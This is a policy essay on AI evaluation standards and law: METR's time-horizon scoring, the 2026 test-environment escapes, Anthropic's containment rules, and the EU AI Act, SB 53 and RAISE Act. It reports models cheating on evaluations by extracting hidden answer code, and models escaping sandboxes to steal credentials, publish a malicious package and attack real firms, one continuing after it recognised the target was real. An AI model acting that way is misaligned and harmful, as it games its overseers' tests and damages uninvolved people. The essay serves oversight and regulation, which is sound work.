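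The Chinese document closest to a dangerous-capability standard is a voluntary framework from outside government, released in July 2025 by the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. For biological risks it names the benchmarks WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. The Frontier Model Forum also lists LAB-Bench and the wider WMDP set, so American and Chinese evaluators already share some methods despite having no common standard.

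Shanghai AI Lab applied its framework in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) and could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. The lab added that stronger claims would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment. Naming a benchmark makes a test repeatable, but someone still has to work out what the score means for a real attack. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require evaluations of catastrophic risk and to make developers maintain such frameworks.

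### One model, three scores

Two evaluators can run the same tasks on the same model and still report very different abilities. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts as cheating any attempt that exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depended on how it treated these attempts.

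| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator discards those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the first figure is below 50%, so the choice of rule decides whether tasks of that length fall within the model's time horizon. If a law required stronger safeguards for any model with an estimated horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual rule but covered under either of the others.

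Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the evaluation is testing whether the model can do the work as instructed. This could be misleading for a cyber threat, because finding hidden code takes skill and an attacker wouldn't care about the rules of the exercise. But counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

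METR did not regard any of the three numbers as robust. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. The conclusion was reasonable, but a regulator could not have reached it from the time-horizon test alone, and some of the evidence came from the company whose model was being tested.

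The international network warns about cheating and recommends sealed test environments and automated transcript scans, but it doesn't settle how to score the attempts these scans flag. A standard could require evaluators to publish all three results, their definition of cheating and the number of attempts affected. It should also standardise the wording of the instructions, since METR thinks this can affect how often a model cheats. A legal threshold would still need a single scoring rule. In cyber tests, it would make sense to record a break-out as a separate finding, because it is evidence of the ability being tested.

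### Break-ins during tests

A model that looks for shortcuts can also do damage outside the test. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* traces the escape to a flaw in a package-registry proxy, which the test environment used to obtain software. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the models.

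Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company then reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. All three incidents involved test environments run by the outside evaluator Irregular, and the models' task was to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional network. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

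In the most serious incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained the real company's credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. The model eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning but continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

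Irregular's environment also caused a problem for OpenAI, whose model attacked a real website in a separate test, according to SC Media. The site's domain matched the name of a fictional target. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to the same problem in one test scenario, so a single contractor's mistake had affected evaluations for two of the largest developers.

UK AISI reported an incident of its own in August. It had given the agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a small number of runs in which the agents went well beyond the task and acted against real people.

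These failures interrupted testing. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, and its outside evaluators could not resume cyber tests of unreleased models for several weeks. Reuters reported on 31 August that those tests had restarted. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its testing. If a law required a cyber test before every release, a containment failure like these would leave a developer unable to comply, or tempt it to resume testing too early.

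Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the rules the company has asked outside organisations to accept before testing unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards.

1. By default, run the test in a hardened environment with no internet access. The only outside connection should be to the model itself, and evaluators should verify this before every evaluation.
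2. Ask the model to try to escape from the environment first, under close human supervision. Check as well that the task has a solution, because agents tend to look elsewhere when it doesn't.
3. State the permitted targets and actions in every prompt, and phrase the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", which may be false.
4. Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic in real time. If the model goes beyond the permitted scope, end the exercise and alert a person.

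An auditor could check most of this from records. UK AISI independently committed to controlling internet access more tightly, monitoring in real time and reassessing how it designs its tests. Two major testing organisations have arrived at much the same method, and standards usually begin this way. But Anthropic's rules cover only its own partners, and Anthropic decides what happens to those that break them.

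The hardest question for a common rule is when to allow internet access. A sealed environment is safer, but tests run in one may understate what a model could do for an attacker who is online. Anthropic allows exceptions if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. A formal standard would have to define "reliably", perhaps by requiring evaluators to stage break-outs and count how many the monitor catches.

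Some of this advice already existed. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's guidance on 23 July, the day Anthropic began its review. The guidance recommended turning off unnecessary internet access and carefully isolating test environments, but mainly to prevent cheating, and it was voluntary.

SC Media's columnist would put the missing obligation into contracts. If an evaluator discovers months after testing that it misconfigured an environment, its customers should be able to find out whether their tests were affected. This requires a lasting record of the version and configuration used in each test. Contracts can introduce such a rule without waiting for a standards body, but two companies can agree to weak terms that suit them both.

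The incidents have also changed what the tests cover. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added an exercise, deliberately misconfigured so that the model can't solve it within the rules, to see whether the model breaks them.

### Slow standards and vague laws

Critics object that standards take too long to write and that the companies bound by them help to write them. The EU's experience supports the first complaint. The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the supporting standards were unfinished. The EU postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by their own EU safety rules. According to the National Law Review, the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date.

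The same episode is also the best argument for standards. A company has to know what "appropriate" accuracy or risk management means before it can comply, and a regulator has to know before it can prove a breach. The EU could have enforced the duties without the standards, but then companies would have had to guess what the duties required, and courts would have had to fill in the details case by case.

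It was a mistake to let the Act depend so heavily on standards that might arrive late. If a missing standard postpones the law, companies that oppose it have a reason to slow the drafting. The Act does allow the European Commission to write its own common specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver. A law on dangerous-capability evaluations could make this kind of fallback automatic, for example by requiring developers to use a government institute's published method until a formal standard replaces it.

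The complaint about authorship applies most strongly to the Frontier Model Forum. Its reports rest mainly on its members' practices, and a clause that accepts any rigorous method requires very little of those members. But developers know more than anyone else about testing their own models, so a committee without them would probably write impractical rules. The open questions are who else should take part and who should have the final say.

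Outsiders can comment on NIST's drafts. Princeton researchers submitted findings on the reliability of AI agents in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), and civil rights groups sent a *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum commented in September 2025 on NIST's outline of a testing standard. But a right to comment gives outsiders much less influence than a vote would. The UK AI Security Institute is also working with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, though its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) makes clear that it isn't trying to impose requirements.

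Evaluators have begun to write rules for their own independence. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer, receive no payment that depends on their findings, keep full editorial control, and disclose what access they had. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol did not fully meet these conditions, because OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

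More fundamentally, the science may not be ready for technical standards. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that results vary more as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents.

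Models can outgrow a benchmark in months, which is a good reason not to fix test questions or pass marks in a formal standard yet. It is a much weaker reason to delay rules about conduct, because whatever the next model can do, evaluators will still need to seal the test environment, keep the logs, separate tuning tasks from scored ones and disclose how they counted cheating. Such rules can also be written quickly; Anthropic wrote its containment rules within about a month of disclosing the incidents. A standards body could start with conduct rules and leave the choice of tasks to guidance that evaluators can revise more often.

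In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Miles Brundage argues that frontier AI governance needs standards for safety and security, incentives for developers to follow them, and evidence that they have done so. He uses "standard" to mean any detailed, agreed account of what is safe enough, whether or not a formal body has issued it. He notes that some formal standards are behind paywalls and have few readers.

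Each of these elements depends on the others, as do the three requirements that Anderljung and colleagues set out in 2023. NIST's guidance gives developers a process but sets no penalty for ignoring it, and METR's three estimates show that a test result can settle little when there is no agreement on how to count. A clear standard also makes a skipped test easier to detect, because an inspector can look for a specific missing step. In the earlier model of two competing developers, easier detection means a smaller fine is enough to deter skipping.

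Brundage would prefer a federal law that fines companies for violating a specific set of standards. He also wants other forms of pressure, such as government procurement rules and lower insurance premiums for companies that meet a higher standard. A company that could tolerate a fine might still worry about losing its insurance or a government contract. For evidence, he would combine public disclosure, outside assessment and whistleblower protection.

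A precise standard can also encourage companies to comply with its wording and ignore the danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that audits could become a checkbox exercise or fall behind the industry. It proposes a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The new body would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This arrangement would limit the industry's control over the rules, but every revision would have to wait for government approval.

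## The European Union: a legal duty to evaluate, with the details in a code of practice

The European Union made testing compulsory before evaluators had agreed on a standard. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them, and since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine those that don't. The Act contains very little about how to test. Most of the detail is in a code of practice, which developers can choose whether to sign.

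### Which models the duty covers

The duty applies to general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". The European Commission uses this term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to have the capabilities that put it in this group if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

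A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) by the number of training tokens, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens comes to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. The threshold is a tenth of the general one in President Biden's 2023 order, so it covers more models. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it. The Commission must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary.

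Developers can't avoid the duty by being based abroad or releasing a model under an open licence. The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is established. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) adds that the Act's exemptions for open-source models don't extend to those with systemic risk. The Act therefore covers the most capable downloadable models, as well as Chinese developers, whom the American vetting scheme reportedly leaves out.

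The Act still has gaps. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Unlike Biden's order, the Act does not set a separate, lower threshold for models trained on biological data, and a specialised biology model may not count as general-purpose.

### Why the Act relies on a code

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires developers of these models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from a model's development, release or use, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The article doesn't specify a test, token budget or pass mark, so a developer can't tell from it whether a cyber test needs 2.5 million tokens per task or 100 million, both of which UK AISI has used.

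A harmonised standard could eventually settle such questions. A European standards body adopts one at the Commission's request to support a particular EU law. A company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the Commission must treat it as meeting the legal duties the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a harmonised standard required ten attempts at each cyber task, with 100 million tokens per attempt, a developer with logs showing it had done this would not have to defend either number. It would still have to justify anything the standard left out, such as its choice of biology tests.

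No such standard exists yet for frontier models. Article 56 therefore has the Commission's AI Office organise the drafting of codes of practice, and Article 55 allows developers to rely on one until a standard is published. A code can help a company demonstrate compliance, but only a harmonised standard gives it the presumption of conformity. Using a code let the duties for frontier models take effect on time, while those for high-risk AI waited for standards.

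Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in consultation with companies and other groups, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter deals with dangerous capabilities, and separate chapters cover transparency and copyright. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

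Refusing to sign the code does not exempt Meta from the Act. Under Article 55, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, reports that the AI Office expects companies to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). If that is right, the AI Office uses the code's contents to judge even companies that rejected it, though they may use different methods if they can prove those methods are adequate.

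### One model's route to the European market

Suppose a company that has signed the code plans to launch a model in Europe on Monday 2 November. The Act required it to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training would use more than 10^25 FLOP, and it has already done so.

The company has to finalize its safety framework at least two weeks before the launch. The framework must set out when the company will test during development, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company has to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them, providing support and monitoring, and assuring that the whole arrangement works.

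Next, the company identifies the risks. Every signatory must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, offensive cyber capabilities and harmful manipulation, then look for any other risks its model might create. It must do this even if its own framework sets no threshold for one of these dangers, as with cyberattacks at Anthropic and persuasion at OpenAI.

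During the evaluation, testers have to put in enough elicitation to match what a realistic attacker could manage, guard against a model that deliberately underperforms, and find out how well the safeguards hold up under attack. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. For a launch on 2 November, testing would have to start by 5 October, and it would end on the last working day before the launch. A company that wanted time to act on a bad result would have to start earlier, with a less finished model, and then show that later changes didn't affect the results, the point on which OpenAI and its critics disagreed over o1.

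Outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The company can skip outside testing for a particular risk if the new model is at least about as safe as one it has already assessed and found acceptable. It can also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its decision. Like the Frontier Model Forum's relative assessments, the exception for similar models could let small increases in ability add up, here without any outside test along the way.

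The company then compares the results with the risk tiers in its own framework and decides, with a safety margin, whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must reduce the risk before going ahead. This commitment still applies to Anthropic, which has dropped its own general promise to pause. The weakness is that the code contains no common pass mark, so each company sets its own tiers. A regulator can ask for the reasoning behind them, which no one could do under the Seoul commitments.

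By launch day, the company must give the AI Office a Model Report containing its test results, the outside evaluators' reports and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk. In some cases it can submit an interim version and send the full report up to 15 business days later. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so the launch can go ahead before an official has read it. The company must publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

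### What "appropriate access" allows an evaluator to find

Signatories have to give evaluators "appropriate" access to a model, but the code doesn't define what this means in practice. It accepts three standards: best practice among developers, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match each standard with a level of access.

| Level | What evaluators get | What they can establish | What they can miss |
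|---|---|---|---|
| AL1: black box ("best practice") | Queries to the model, including versions without safety training; its written reasoning; safety filters they can switch off | Obvious vulnerabilities, and often whether the model is refusing a task or can't do it | Abilities their prompts don't bring out; backdoors and some jailbreaks |
| AL2: grey box ("state of the art") | AL1, plus further training on their own data, the probabilities behind the model's answers, and details of the company's test methods | A more reliable upper limit on dangerous ability; more of the weaknesses in the safeguards | Behaviour that only the model's internal computations reveal; mistakes in tests whose full records they can't see |
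| AL3: white box ("more innovative") | AL2, plus full access to the internal computations, the safety filters and the company's test reports | Hidden abilities, signs of deliberate underperformance, and whether the company reported its results correctly | Dangers that nobody thought to test for |

A backdoor is a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves. An evaluator who can only send prompts is unlikely to find it, because there are too many possible inputs to try.

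Even for behaviour without a hidden trigger, grey-box access can save a great deal of work. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who can only sample answers would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it, since 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05. An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities could calculate the chance of a short, known answer directly. This helps little with a cyberattack that takes hundreds of steps, where training the model further on the task would probably reveal more.

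Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the result. They think companies could offer AL2 now. Deeper access makes it easier to steal a company's secrets or misuse the model, but evaluators can do much of this testing through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. White-box testing is less proven. When the paper came out in January 2026, the evidence for it came from models with public weights, and outside evaluators had not tried it on a closed model.

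These levels are the researchers' interpretation of the code, not the Commission's. The paper is also unclear about whether 20 business days is enough time for evaluators to design their own tests. It includes 20 days in AL1, where it describes evaluators as having too little time for this, but elsewhere it argues that 20 days is enough.

Still, the paper shows how far practice was from the code. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, after signing the code. This suggests that signing had not yet changed much, though it doesn't prove a breach, because the code's 20 days apply to most evaluations, not all. In autumn 2026, OpenAI gave Apollo far more generous access, and Anthropic did the same for METR.

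Since the code measures "appropriate" partly by what developers already do, these voluntary arrangements could gradually raise the standard for everyone. But this also gives developers a reason to limit what they offer, because it may later become the minimum.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Under Article 101, it can also fine a company that refuses to give it access to a model for evaluation.

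For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. If it could gain €100 million by skipping a test, the threat of a fine would deter it only if it expected at least a 7% chance of paying the full amount. The €15 million figure matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The Commission usually begins with a request for information. If the answers are insufficient, it can conduct its own evaluation under Article 92, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. A warning from its scientific panel can also lead to an evaluation. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

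The European Commission can demand much more access than most outside evaluators receive. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, covers source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access that employees have. The Commission can also require a developer to turn off logging that would show what the testers were doing, which could stop the company from learning the test questions or preparing its defence during the evaluation. METR has similar access at Anthropic, but at the company's invitation.

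Finding people to use this access will be harder. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it has to consider any contracts they have had with developers over the previous 12 months. That doesn't automatically rule out organisations such as METR, Apollo and Irregular, but it is a problem for all of them, because the most experienced evaluators gained much of their experience by working with developers. The Commission's own evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), while Apollo is using six people just to assess OpenAI. The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026).

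The Commission can keep a model off the European market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety, and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. A test result that shows danger might not be enough if the developer had followed all the rules. After a full evaluation, however, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if the concern about it is serious and well-founded. Before fining a developer, it must open proceedings, send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

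This is the first scheme discussed so far with both a duty to test and a legal power to stop a release. But that power applies only within the EU. A model the Commission blocked could remain on sale in the United States, and criminals could use it from there to attack European targets.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, though Mondaq dates them to 29 August. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the office. For a year, the law had required these companies to publish a summary, unless their models were old enough to qualify for the transition period. A legal duty without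 enforcement therefore seems not to have been enough for many of them.

The summer's break-ins soon became the main subject. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, as saying that the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She said it had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

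Virkkunen also said the Act requires external experts to test very capable models. This goes further than Article 55, which requires evaluation and adversarial testing but doesn't mention outsiders. The code does require external evaluators, with some exceptions. If the Commission enforces the Act as she described it, a company that hasn't signed the code, such as Meta, would find it hard to defend using only its own staff for testing.

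OpenAI and Anthropic had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company.

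### Does the Act apply inside the laboratory?

Any case over the break-ins will probably depend on whether the Act covers a model that is still being tested. Lawyers disagree about this, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The companies can cite the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, while the Commission can rely on Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development.

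A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took the middle position that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model escapes from the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This is an awkward place to draw the line, because a developer would have no duty to run its tests safely until one of them had gone wrong.

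Bloomberg's sources suggest a better argument, that the break-ins may show the companies had failed to assess the risks of their internal research. This argument fits the wording of Article 55 more closely, at least for models that a company also sells in Europe. It is much harder to apply to the internal research model involved in one of Anthropic's incidents, if Anthropic never put that model on the market.

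The European Commission's *General FAQ* indicates that using a model internally can count as placing it on the market if that use is essential to providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that only helps a company's researchers build the next one may meet neither condition, even if it has dangerous abilities and access to sensitive systems.

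### Vague terms, costs and delayed releases

Critics are largely right that the rules are vague. Terms such as "appropriate" access, "acceptable" risk and "state of the art" let a developer choose the less demanding interpretation. In October 2026, more than a year after the code came out, the Commission published a report on how to interpret just one of the chapter's ten commitments, the one on allocating responsibility within a company. But more precise wording could have become outdated. A token budget set in July 2025, for example, would probably be too small by now. Publishing worked examples and decisions from real cases would help more, and the Commission can do that without reopening the Act.

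The largest burden on developers is probably time. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer evaluations occupy staff and can interfere with release schedules, though they think companies could limit this by borrowing practices from other industries. Most of the large signatories already test for several of these dangers under their own frameworks, so the Act adds less work for them than it appears to. A small developer whose model was trained with just over 10^25 FLOP has much the same duties but fewer people to carry them out.

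It is harder to say whether the Act has delayed releases in Europe. Meta withheld a multimodal Llama model from the EU in 2024 and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, but that was before the evaluation duties applied, and the dispute was mainly about personal data in training. The code does create an incentive for delay, because its deadlines depend on the European launch. A developer could release a model in the United States first and finish its European evaluation later. European customers would wait longer, and attackers could use the model against European hospitals and banks before the AI Office had received its safety report.

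Some evidence suggests that the Act has changed what developers do. Mätzler reports that the AI Office took a cooperative approach before August 2026 and now expects providers to have used that time to prepare. OpenAI and Anthropic also report serious incidents to a regulator, which no voluntary pledge had required of them. The evidence that the Act has changed testing is weaker. Developers published many safety frameworks in 2025, but they had also promised to do so in Seoul. OpenAI and Anthropic expanded outside access within months of the Commission's questions about external evaluators, but by then their models had broken into other companies' systems, so either the questions or the break-ins could explain the change.

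Political pressure could also weaken enforcement. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and a formal case against OpenAI and Anthropic would test how far the Commission is willing to resist him. Civil society groups have urged EU leaders to support full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). If the Commission does resist, a developer that wants to sell in both the EU and the US may find it simplest to complete the European evaluation before launching anywhere, since it would have to do it anyway.

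## Disclosure laws in California and New York

California and New York take a lighter approach than the EU. Their laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and disclose what they found when they release a model. Neither state specifies which tests developers must run or what score is too dangerous. But both make the frameworks legally binding, whereas companies could previously ignore their own frameworks without breaking any AI law.

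### What California requires

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later reinforcement learning and other modifications, so the law covers a model that took 8 × 10^25 FLOP in its original training and another 3 × 10^25 afterwards.

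The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. This exempts smaller companies from those duties, but a company's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A new laboratory could raise $10 billion from investors and train a very capable model before it sold anything. It would have to publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses and the languages it supports, but would not have to publish a risk assessment. The law's fines also apply only to large developers.

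SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, committed a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A cyberattack in which a criminal closely directs the model seems to fall outside this definition, although cyber evaluations are partly meant to measure how much a model would help such a person.

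A large developer has five main duties.

1. Framework: it must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company sets capability thresholds, assesses models against them, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights and manages the risks of internal use, among other things.
2. Release report: by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how far third-party evaluators were involved. A system card, the document that companies already publish about a new model, is enough if it includes this information.
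3. Internal use: it must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. It does this every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its own.
4. Incidents: it must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
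5. Honesty: it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

The law also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer can't retaliate against them for telling the attorney general about a serious danger or a breach of the law, and a large developer must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The people who ran a test can tell whether the company's system card describes it accurately, which a reader of the card can't. Employees in other jobs have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

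### A testing plan that the company writes itself

In its analysis, a California State Assembly committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Developers have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

Suppose company A's framework promises ten attempts at each cyber task, with 100 million tokens per attempt, and company B's promises one attempt with 1 million tokens. Both companies then release a model after a single attempt with 1 million tokens. Only company A has broken the law, though the evidence about the two models is equally poor. Developers also set their own thresholds. They have to describe how they do so, but there is no common pass mark, and the state can't stop a release just because a model has crossed a threshold. The company's framework determines what happens in that case.

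Companies therefore have a reason to promise less, or to promise it in vaguer terms. SB 53 makes precise promises riskier, but it did not create this problem, since Anthropic had replaced several of its numbers with general requirements before the law existed. Companies can also change their frameworks. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its main promise to pause. The law allows such a change if the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a developer may be able to release a model under weaker rules before the public has seen them.

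The law still makes it harder for a company to depart quietly from its framework. A company that no longer wants to run a test has to change the framework and give a reason, or risk a penalty. It must also state in advance how it decides when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. OpenAI and its critics disagreed on a similar question about o1, when no law required the company to have an answer.

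### New York's version

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, it would have barred developers from releasing models that they determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December but objected that its obligations lacked "adequate specificity". She had negotiated changes with lawmakers and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

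The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of its wording from SB 53 and drops the ban. The ban would have attached a legal consequence to a bad test result, which neither state's law now does. However, a developer might have escaped the ban by testing its model poorly and never determining that it was dangerous. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

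The two laws still differ in several ways.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds to believe that one occurred |
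| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the office agrees to |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not its test results. Although the requirement resembles a licence, the act gives the office no power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed.

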